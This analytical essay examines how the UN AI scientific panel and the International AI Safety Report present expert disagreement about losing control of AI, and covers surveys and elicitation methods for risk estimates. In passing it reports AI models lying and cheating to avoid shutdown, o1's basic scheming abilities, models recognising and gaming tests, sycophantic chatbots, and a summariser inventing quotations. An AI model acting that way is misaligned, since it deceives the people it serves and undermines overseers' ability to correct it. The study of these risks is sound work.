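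### Loss of control compared with the economy

The members discuss loss of control in four parts of the report. In the part on measurement, they connect it with deception and mention models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. In the part on agents, they write that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately handle systems that pursue hidden goals or recognise when they are being tested. They cite no source for that paragraph. Shortly afterwards, they report that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code. "Some forecasters" expect this to speed up progress, and the members add that it makes loss of control more likely.

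The security section lists keeping agents controllable among the "unsolved problems". The governance section says that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "remain underdeveloped", citing a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI. A paper that old can explain why the problem is hard, but it cannot show that the problem was still unsolved in 2026.

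None of these passages contains a probability, a date or a definition of loss of control. A reader learns that the risk is rising, but not whether it is rising from one in a million or one in ten. The members also don't mention that some prominent researchers consider the whole scenario speculative.

For economic forecasts, the members instead give a wide range of estimates. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Middling estimates put the economy 5–7% larger over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. The members also cite a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The economists' median forecast for US productivity growth was 1.2% a year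 by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly.

According to a footnote, the survey's organisers compared how much the forecasts varied within each scenario of AI progress with how much they varied between scenarios, and found that the vast majority of the disagreement was within scenarios. Experts who assumed the same progress in AI still disagreed about its effect on the economy, mainly because they had different views of how labour markets would absorb it. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore resolve little of the disagreement. Bengio told reporters almost the opposite at the launch, saying that economists typically disagree because each has "a different mental picture" of where AI is going.

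The economic passage describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity in the main text, but as total productivity growth in the footnote. The forecasts also use different measures, which makes them hard to compare. Even so, a finance minister can learn from the passage how wide the range of forecasts is, whom the researchers asked and what the experts disagree about.

| Subject | What the panel reports | Range or conflicting results shown? | Among the listed evidence gaps? |
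|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The risk "grows significantly"; control methods are underdeveloped | No | No |
| Economic growth | Forecasts from under 1% more productivity to tenfold output | Yes | Yes |
| Jobs | Employment of young US workers in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% in relative terms; Danish data show almost no effect | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological attacks | AI is lowering the expertise required; the extent of the risk is poorly understood | No | Yes |

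The members also reported a disagreement about elections. They write that some experts attribute recent cases of interference to AI, while others "contest that characterization". So the report's format would have allowed a similar sentence about loss of control.

The final chapter lists seven areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions": productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors, the environment, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and effects on individuals and society. The members call these examples, so leaving out loss of control does not imply that the evidence on it is solid. Still, they admit that they don't know how likely AI is to help someone start a pandemic, but do not say the same about loss of control, for which the evidence is at least as thin.

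### Agreement, compromise or omission

The members may simply have agreed. Most of what they wrote about loss of control describes the current state of testing and oversight, and people with very different fears can accept that description. Ressa said that scientists from every region "looked at the same evidence and arrived at the same place". Agreement would explain the report's statements well but not its omissions, because people who agree that the methods are immature may still disagree about how much danger follows.

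Compromise would explain the missing sentences. Members who could not agree on the size of the risk may have settled for saying that it is growing. The uneven wording also suggests bargaining. Methods of control are "lacking" in the executive summary but only "underdeveloped" in the chapter on governance. However, 40 people wrote the text in six weeks, and they may not have had time to reconcile its parts.

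The members could also have overlooked the disagreement about loss of control because they were rushed. For the economy, they had a survey that came with an analysis of the disagreement, but for loss of control they would have had to set out the competing positions themselves. However, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and the members cite repeatedly, explains why experts disagree about loss of control. That makes an oversight less plausible, though still possible.

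The members probably did agree about the state of control methods and did not address the probability. The published record does not show whether they negotiated that omission or never discussed it. It also does not show whether anyone proposed a number or a paragraph on the disagreement, who objected to what, or how many of the 40 members would defend the sentence about a significantly growing risk. The climate panel publishes its drafts and reviewers' comments, so a historian can trace a deleted sentence. The AI panel's report includes no such record, and its members describe wider consultation with outside experts as a step still to come. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but on the subject that divides AI experts most sharply, it documented only the consensus.

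### Why broad agreement suits the UN, and what it costs

The panel writes for 193 member states, most of which cannot test a leading AI model themselves. By the UN's count, 118 countries take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance. A ministry without specialists cannot judge between Hinton and LeCun, and it may distrust an assessment from Washington or Beijing. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, praises the report as a common starting point that lets more countries argue from the same evidence. The panel includes scientists from the United States, China and Russia, so no government can easily dismiss its report as a rival's propaganda.

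The panel also has the advantage of speed, having produced its report within four months of its first meeting. Oweke puts the assessment cycle at three years for the equivalent UN-backed body on biodiversity and six to seven for the climate panel. Bengio's panel was faster largely because it did not have to negotiate the text with governments. It can also issue short thematic briefs between annual reports, the next of which is due before the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027.

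Publishing only what members broadly agree on also gives political opponents less to attack, because the report leaves out any one member's most extreme prediction. Ressa said that the absence of recommendations makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", and Bengio warned that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. This protection has limits, since the United States voted against the panel anyway.

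Each of these advantages has a drawback. Oweke points out that the older panels' long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, which gives their findings scientific weight, and he expects the AI panel's thematic briefs to receive less scrutiny than its annual reports. Keeping governments out also means that no government has committed itself to the text the way delegations do when they approve a climate summary, so any government can ignore the AI report without embarrassment. Developing countries had argued in the negotiations for a modest link to governments and more say over nominations, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

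Companies may have more influence than governments do. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. Because the text depends on broad agreement, each of them has some say over sentences about their employer's products. There is no evidence that any of them used this influence to soften a finding, but there would be none even if they had, because the panel doesn't publish objections.

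At the launch, an AFP reporter asked whether it was enough for the panel to describe the problem, given that climate scientists had done that for decades without much effect. Bengio answered that scientists remain free to campaign in their own names, as he and Ressa do. Readers therefore get both the panel's findings and personal views from the same people. In that day's press release (United Nations, 2026), Ressa called the risks "to our species" too high, which is a stronger claim than anything the panel wrote about loss of control. A journalist could easily attribute her view to all 40 members.

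A panel could keep its common text and still show where members part ways. Researchers at Oxford have proposed dissenting footnotes for this purpose.

### What is known and what is extrapolated

Three members spoke about catastrophic risk at an event in New York on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, had claimed that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all" before 2030. AFP asked the panel's members about such statements, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people describe AI either as the end of everything or as nothing to worry about, and said the truth was more nuanced.

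Bengio made a more useful distinction between what scientists know about the risks and what they can only have "plausibly extrapolated" from that knowledge, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. He also asked for a rational discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. All three disliked the shouting, but they may well disagree about how great the danger is. Someone who thinks the risk is small could have made Barral's remark, while Bengio has spent years arguing that governments should prepare for the worst.

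His distinction would have improved the July report. It says that some models have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down, which is an observation, and that the risk of losing control grows significantly as agents gain autonomy, which is a plausible extrapolation, but it doesn't tell readers which is which. The panel's chapter on the future of the technology describes a single path, which ends with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration". The heading calls this possible, but the chapter includes no alternative in which progress stalls. Yet Bengio told reporters at the launch that some researchers believe AI has already reached a plateau. He saw no evidence for that, but he also called runaway self-improvement "just one plausible scenario" and said he was agnostic about it.

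If the panel had marked which statements were extrapolations, members who doubted the extrapolations could still have signed the observations without reservation. Readers would also have seen where in the text the experts began to disagree.

### Agreeing on what to study instead

Singapore's government has instead organised agreement on which research is most urgent. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sets out the first version, which followed an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee sent a draft to everyone attending and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, aiming to keep "points of broad consensus". The committee covered only technical research on making AI trustworthy and left out research on AI policy.

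Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, updated the list after a second meeting in May 2026. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and of government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. Their priorities for loss of control are much more specific than anything in the UN report:

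- tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested
- clear limits, or "red lines", for abilities that would let a system undermine human control
- ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems
- methods to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable, so that people can monitor it
- measures of how far companies have automated their own AI research

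People can agree on such a list without agreeing on the size of the risk. Researchers who expect disaster and sceptics can both want better tests, whether to prove the danger or to refute it. Competing companies and countries can join in too, since much of this work can be shared at little commercial cost, according to Casper and Mindermann. The 2026 edition also added a section on society's resilience to failures and misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour building such resilience, although they regard loss of control as speculative.

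This consensus came from people who accepted an invitation to a conference on AI safety. They probably take the risks more seriously than AI researchers in general, so their agreement doesn't show that the field as a whole would choose the same priorities. The consensus is also not independent of the UN panel, because Bengio helped to steer both editions and Leslie Teo, another panel member, contributed to the second. The document doesn't entirely avoid the size of the risk either. It states that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years", and it doesn't report whether any contributor objected.

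A list of research priorities is most useful to a science ministry with money to spend. It doesn't show the ministry how much to spend, because a government that puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in a thousand will want a smaller programme than one that puts it at one in ten. It also doesn't help a regulator who needs a judgement about the danger before the studies on Singapore's list are finished.

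## The International AI Safety Report: describing disagreement in the text

For a regulator who cannot wait for new research, the International AI Safety Report comes closest to explaining what experts think now and why they disagree. It can record a dispute without settling it, and each edition has described the dispute over loss of control differently.

### Who decides the wording

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the countries present, the EU and the UN agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The team published the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in January 2025, before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, before one in India. The number of contributors grew from 75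 to 96 and then to more than 100. The British government runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Bengio wrote in the first two forewords that the government had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence".

A writing team of more than 30 people drafted the 2026 edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to experts nominated by governments and international organisations, to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and to companies and civil society groups. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers took up comments "where appropriate". The writers jointly had full discretion over the content, and the chair had ultimate responsibility for it.

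The governments' nominees, some of them academics and others officials, form the Expert Advisory Panel. In January 2025, for example, the American member worked at the Department of Commerce. The countries named in 2026 include China but not the United States. The nominees helped to shape the scope of the interim report, but in 2026 they gave "technical feedback only". The published procedure has no stage at which governments approve the text, so a delegation cannot strike out a sentence as it can in a climate summary, and no government has committed itself to the findings.

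Bengio kept AI companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but later invited them to submit evidence. By 2026 the reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which sell the systems the report discusses.

### What contributors endorse

The long list of names suggests more agreement than the contributors have given. The first two versions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. In late 2025 the team softened this slightly to "necessarily" represent, in the second of two short updates to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and kept the change in the 2026 edition. Under either wording, a minister cannot infer that Hinton, Narayanan or the Chinese nominee accepts any particular sentence.

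The interim report and the first full edition both state that their contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Neither lists the questions or identifies who was on which side.

The interim report ends with a page headed "Differing views". Bengio and the secretariat had tried to reach consensus among the governments' nominees, and any nominee who still disagreed with the near-final draft could have the disagreement printed. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland used this option. He found the general tone "excessively negative". He granted that the writers had described the future of AI as open, but he feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would so take less notice. He also wanted more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and he called the lack of material on human-rights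 assessments a significant omission.

The contents pages of the two later editions list no such section. Perhaps no nominee objected, or the team stopped offering the option. The 2025 writers seem to have accepted Seoighe's first point, because they added a warning that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and stressed that people's decisions would determine the outcome. The team later moved the other way on his second point, dropping bias, privacy and the environment from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. It did, however, add a chapter on how AI affects people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

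### Loss of control in 2024

The interim report defined loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents, even once it is clear they are causing harm. It reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time posed no significant risk of this, but experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some considered it a low-likelihood risk that deserved attention because of its severity.

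The report presented some evidence for each side. Worried researchers could point to systems that earn approval in ways their developers did not intend. For instance, chatbots adjust their stated opinions to match the user's, even when the user is wrong, because users then rate them more highly. More capable systems can find more such shortcuts. Mathematical models also suggest that many agents with a goal would resist interference and gather resources, much as Hinton argues.

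Sceptics could reply that most of this mathematics assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over what a system learns to pursue. Better training methods had also made some newer systems easier to control than their predecessors. Some researchers saw little progress towards the kind of autonomous system that the others feared.

The International AI Safety Report did not choose between the two sides. It explained that researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood, and added that scientists' opinions "cannot replace this research".

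### A fuller account in 2025

The 2025 report adopted the definition that the series still uses, under which people have no clear path to regaining control. It kept the three opinions but changed the third group's "low-likelihood" risk to a "modest-likelihood" one.

The report also split the dispute into two questions. The first was whether future systems would have the abilities needed to undermine human control. The report listed ten candidates, including deception, persuasion and the ability to copy themselves. Evidence on this question had grown. Testers commissioned by OpenAI to assess its model o1 before release reported that it had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which means evading oversight to achieve a goal. The report concluded that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that systems will acquire the necessary abilities within several years, but that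 if progress is slower, they are unlikely to do so in that time.

The evidence was mixed on the second question, whether systems would use such abilities against people. In one study, people with little time rated summaries written by an AI system, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations. But developers' growing use of human feedback had substantially reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive answers, and AI tools could help people give better feedback. Researchers had studied systems that only appear to share their overseers' aims, but mainly in artificial experiments.

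The International AI Safety Report described the same piece of evidence differently in 2024 and 2025. Several hundred AI researchers and developers had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The 2024 report noted that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The 2025 report left out this caveat and said that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a reader of the second will think that more experts are worried about loss of control.

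### A quieter summary in 2026

The team published updates in October and November 2025. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that they were needed because the field moves too quickly for one publication a year. He reported that systems could now work on their own for longer, which made them harder to oversee, but he did not say there how likely experts thought loss of control was. The second update covered safeguards and risk management.

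The executive summary of the 2026 edition does not mention that experts disagree about loss of control. It says that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas, and that models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often. Bengio and colleagues describe the dispute and its causes only in the chapter on loss of control.

The same summary describes both positions in economists' disagreement about jobs, but a minister who reads only the summary will miss the dispute among AI researchers. The UN panel's July 2026 report has the same imbalance.

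| Edition | Systems of the time | Expert views on future loss of control, in the executive summary | Possible pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Broad consensus that they lack the capabilities | Experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to mitigate | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid |
| January 2025 | Broad consensus that they lack the capabilities | Within several years: implausible to some, likely to others, and to a third group a modest-likelihood risk with severe consequences | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid |
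| February 2026 | They lack the capabilities but are improving | Not mentioned | A slowdown or plateau, the current pace, or dramatic acceleration |

None of these summaries tells readers how many experts hold each view on loss of control.

Bengio explained some of the changes in his 2026 foreword. The team had narrowed the scope after consultation and added forecasts and scenarios to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes. He did not explain why the summary no longer mentioned the dispute over loss of control. Length is one possible reason, since the executive summary shrank from ten pages to three. The writers also did not explain why they changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". The tests of o1 might justify the change, but the phrase describes what a group of experts believed, and the writers cited no evidence that these experts had changed their minds.

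### Progress to 2030

The International AI Safety Report at first handled disagreement about the speed of AI progress in a similar way. In 2024 it reported that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. It identified the main dispute as whether developers could keep improving systems with more computing power and data or would need new research breakthroughs.

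The 2025 report kept the range but revised the figures behind it. The interim report projected that, if trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times as much computation as the largest models of 2023. The 2025 report put the increase at about 100 times by then and 10,000 times by 2030. It described this growth as probably feasible unless data, chips, money or electricity ran short. Experts disagreed, however, about how much more capable the systems would become.

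The writers finished the report on 5 December 2024. Soon afterwards, before it was published, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note in his own name. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach, and he asked people to read the risk assessments with that in mind.

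In 2026 the team relied less on camps of experts and more on scenarios. It used four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. It also drew on forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. According to the summary, progress could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

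Scenarios let a labour ministry plan for each possible outcome without first deciding which expert to believe. But "plausible" could mean a chance of one in twenty or one in two, so the ministry still doesn't know which plan to fund first. The introduction gives one rough proportion, that most experts expect AI to continue to improve. That makes stagnation look less likely, but it doesn't help the ministry choose between steady progress and an acceleration.

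### Why describe a dispute

The best argument for this approach is that readers learn what a disagreement rests on. A minister can learn from the 2025 report's conditional conclusion, for example, that the danger in the next few years depends heavily on how fast AI progresses, and so know to watch that pace. A single agreed sentence about growing risk would have been much less informative.

Knowing why experts disagree can also prevent a serious misuse of their estimates. The interim report noted that experts' views of the larger risks often depend on how they expect society to respond. An expert might think loss of control unlikely because she expects governments to impose strict rules. A minister who cited her low estimate as a reason to avoid such rules would be removing the condition it depended on. The reasons given in the 2026 edition concern the systems and their deployment more than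 society's response, so its readers could miss this point.

The approach is also fast. Bengio's team delivered the interim report about six months after the Bletchley summit, although its members disagreed about the subject. If they had needed to agree on how likely loss of control is, they would probably have had to drop the topic or water it down. Describing the disagreement instead let people with opposing views work on the same text. The sceptic Sayash Kapoor helped to write both full editions, and Narayanan has advised on all three reports.

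Stating disagreement honestly can also prompt useful work. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), Tegmark and colleagues quoted the 2025 passage and cited its "diversity of opinion" as a reason to develop better methods of assessing the risk. The passage was useful to them, but this doesn't show that it persuaded outsiders, because one of the document's lead authors, Sören Mindermann, had been scientific lead of the Safety Report.

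### How many experts are "some"?

The 2025 sentence about three groups of experts would be true if 90 out of 100 experts thought loss of control implausible, five thought it likely and five fell in between. It would also be true if 90 thought it likely. A minister would want to respond very differently in the two cases, but couldn't tell from the sentence which one applied.

Bengio's team has a reasonable defence for writing "some" instead of giving a percentage: a precise percentage of an ill-defined group could mislead readers more. Nobody keeps a register of people qualified to judge whether AI might escape control, so the result of any count would depend on whom it included. A philosopher who has studied the question for 20 years might qualify, as might an engineer who builds the systems but has never thought about the question.

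But the team has given rough proportions on other subjects. The 2024 report said that "many economists" expected new jobs to offset those lost to AI, and that economists regarded the most extreme scenarios, with a dramatic fall in the demand for human labour, as "relatively fringe". So the format allows words such as "most" and "few". If the writers knew too little about AI researchers' views to use such words, they could at least have told the minister that the proportions were unknown.

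The three groups may be answering different questions. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a research report from November 2025, found no clear and widely usable definition of "loss of control" in writing about AI or in other safety-critical industries. It also points out that the term already has legal consequences. A California law includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of advanced AI must identify and report, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a risk that companies must assess. The Safety Report's definition changed between 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 version covers outcomes ranging from a nuisance, like a computer virus that nobody can eradicate, to human extinction.

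### False balance

*False balance* means presenting two views as equally supported when one has much more evidence or many more supporters. A broadcaster creates it by giving ten minutes each to a climate scientist and someone who denies global warming, even if both describe their own opinions accurately. The 2025 report gives one short clause each to the experts who think loss of control is implausible and those who think it is likely. Readers can't judge whether this is fair without knowing how many experts hold each view and how good their arguments are.

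The International AI Safety Report avoided false balance where the evidence was clear. It reported a broad consensus that existing systems could not escape control, and did not cite a dissenter just for balance. It also assessed the evidence separately from expert opinion. For example, it said that some of the most important mathematical models "wrongly assume" that a system is equally likely to learn any lesson consistent with its training.

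A more serious problem is that the word "some" can hide how weakly a view is supported. The sceptical evidence in the 2025 chapter mostly shows that nobody has proved the danger, which is a good reason for uncertainty but doesn't make loss of control implausible. Yann LeCun's argument that engineers will build safer designs would support that stronger claim, but the chapter doesn't include it. The view that loss of control is likely is no better supported. Misbehaviour in today's weak systems shows that training can go wrong, and the chapter states that the mathematical results do not directly imply that systems are likely to undermine control in practice. The text therefore includes experts at both extremes without requiring them to defend their estimates.

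A panel could correct this without counting how many experts hold each position. It could print the best argument for each position, followed by the strongest evidence against it. Readers would then see which positions can be defended against criticism.

### A chair with a known position

Of the three opinions in the 2025 report, the third is closest to Bengio's public position: loss of control has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because of its severity. It looks like the sensible compromise because it comes after two extremes, and a sceptic may suspect that Bengio, as chair, presented his own view as the moderate one.

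The suspicion is understandable but hard to confirm. Many people hold the middle view, and the order in which the writers list the opinions proves nothing about their motives. The chair shares control of the content with a team that has included Kapoor. The 2025 chapter also makes several concessions that an alarmist editor would have cut, including the criticism of the mathematical models and the statement that loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic.

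These checks depend on people whose disagreements the public does not see. The climate panel publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, but the Safety Report's description of its process mentions no such step. When reviewers and writers disagree about how to describe an opinion, the writers decide, and they do not have to explain their decision publicly.

Bengio's note on o3 sets a better example. He signed it, explained that the new evidence had arrived after the deadline, and admitted that the result had surprised him, so readers could tell it was one person's interpretation. But no other contributor had a page of their own in that edition, and footnotes in the summary referred readers to the chair's note whenever the pace of progress came up. The team could have offered the same space to a contributor who thought the o3 results were less important. It could also ask a few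 people from each camp to confirm that the text describes their view fairly, which would take days rather than months.

### Too alarming, or too mild

Seoighe's complaint about the interim report's tone extends beyond loss of control. He feared that readers who see one danger after another will give up. Part of the reply is that the team was assigned to study risks, and the writers said plainly that AI's benefits, though vast, were outside their scope. A minister who wants to weigh benefits against risks therefore needs another source for the benefits. But this only explains the tone, and readers may still come away with the bleak impression that worried Seoighe.

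Someone who thinks the danger is urgent could make the opposite complaint. The 2025 report mentioned that some experts take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome of losing control, but the 2026 summary does not mention extinction. The summary's statement that current systems lack the capabilities to escape control also predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. A minister reading it in October 2026 should therefore not assume that "current systems" includes the newest ones, although the incidents do not show that the statement was wrong when it was written, or that anyone has since lost control for good.

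A report can be open to criticism from both directions without being balanced, because the two complaints are about different things. It can be gloomier than necessary about AI in general and still include too little about the worst case.

### Speed and political authority

The Safety Report can describe disputes quickly because no government has to approve the description. This also limits its political authority. A minister who dislikes a finding can point to the disclaimer and truthfully say that the report does not represent his government's view, even if that government nominated a member of the advisory panel.

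If governments had to approve the text line by line, they would find the report harder to disown, but producing it would take much longer. The climate panel's assessments take years, whereas Bengio's team published its two updates within about two months. Negotiators might also refuse to let the writers describe a dispute as unresolved when their governments had already chosen a side. A single body can therefore hardly produce both a rapid account of a changing science and a text that governments have committed to.

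Two bodies could divide the work. Bengio and colleagues already describe their narrower scope as complementing the UN panel, which has a General Assembly mandate and covers more subjects. But that panel also writes without government approval, so governments would still not have formally accepted any text. Their delegates could negotiate a short statement at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, starting from the scientists' account and saying which findings they accept. The scientists could then keep publishing at their own pace, and a government that rejected a finding would have to do so openly.

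## Putting numbers on disagreement: surveys, elicitation and ranges

Bengio's team wrote in 2025 that loss of control seemed likely to some experts and implausible to others, but without numbers, readers could not tell how far apart the two groups were. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates that well-known people have given for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Hinton's is 10–20% and Bengio's is 20%, so they differ by a factor of two at most. LeCun's is below 0.01%. Bengio and LeCun could both honestly call a catastrophe "unlikely", even though Bengio's estimate is more than 2,000 times higher.

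Numbers can also show that a public disagreement is smaller than it looks, and a panel that asks the same question every year can see whether opinions have changed. But some people on that list gave numbers for human extinction and others for a permanent loss of human power. Expert elicitation is meant to ensure that everyone answers the same question.

### How an elicitation works

The result of a survey can depend heavily on which experts the organisers choose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Of its 272 participants, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and nine worked for a leading AI company. Among those who gave their region, 79% came from North America or Europe and two came from Africa. People who choose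 to work on a danger probably take it more seriously than others in their field do, so a panel that wants to know what the whole field thinks has to recruit more widely.

A survey question must name an event, a deadline and any conditions, because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the answer was 2042, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Since an occupation is a set of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

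Organisers can also misreport the answers to a carefully worded question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the members of its standing panel of AI experts what share of the panel would describe AI progress as "rapid" at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first published as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the error after criticism, as comments under its *Introducing LEAP* show.

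Each expert then writes down an estimate alone, so that no one is swayed by the first number mentioned. A good interviewer asks for a low and a high value before the best guess, then asks what could make the true value fall outside that range, because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The experts compare their reasons only after this, and often find that they had different events in mind. Each expert then revises the estimate in private, and the organisers combine the results or publish them all.

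The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 followed these steps on a large scale. According to Rose Hadshar, who described it with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part from June to October. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Even so, the two groups changed their views on AI very little over months of debate.

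### Weighting experts by their test results

Organisers who combine experts' estimates usually count every expert equally. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

For each question, an expert gives three values, which she should think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she judges her own uncertainty well, over 20 questions the truth will fall below her lowest value about once, between her lowest and middle values about nine times, between her middle and highest values about nine times, and above her highest value about once. Her *calibration* score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from that pattern by chance. Her *information*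 score rises as her ranges get narrower. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get her weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

Suppose one expert scores 0.6 for calibration and 1 for information, while another scores 0.05 and 2 because their ranges are much narrower but too often miss the true answer. The products are 0.6 and 0.1, so the first expert gets 86% of the weight and the second 14%.

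Cooke's method has already helped with the problem the climate panel faced in 2007. In a 2019 study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used it to combine the judgements of 22 ice-sheet specialists, and found that sea level could plausibly rise by more than two metres by 2100 under high emissions. The climate panel drew on their work for the low-likelihood case in its 2021 report.

Bamber's group could test its specialists on their knowledge of ice. An AI panel could ask its experts to predict how a new model will score on a test of deception, but an expert who predicts such results well may be no better than others at judging whether people could regain control of an AI system after losing it.

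### What researchers and forecasters have answered

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, about 15% of those invited, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

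Other respondents, chosen at random, got different versions of the question. In the version that named people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%, even though a disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than a disaster from any cause. Respondents may not have contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version and many probably rounded to 5% or 10%. But the discrepancy means that a government can learn very little from a difference between 5% and 10% in such a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* presents the random assignment as a check on wording, which the results passed in the sense that every version had a median of 5% or 10%. Depending on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, according to the peer-reviewed paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

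AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions, with 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The median had doubled from 5% in a year, but if many people round their answers, a small shift in opinion could produce that jump.

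In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites the same survey's quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%. Even if a minister ignores the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, the rest differ by a factor of up to 25.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a narrower question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, it was 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates. Optimists and pessimists agreed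 that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a huge one.

The institute's summary omits the number of experts who answered, and medians don't show how far they disagreed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's earlier forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. For instance, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

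| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
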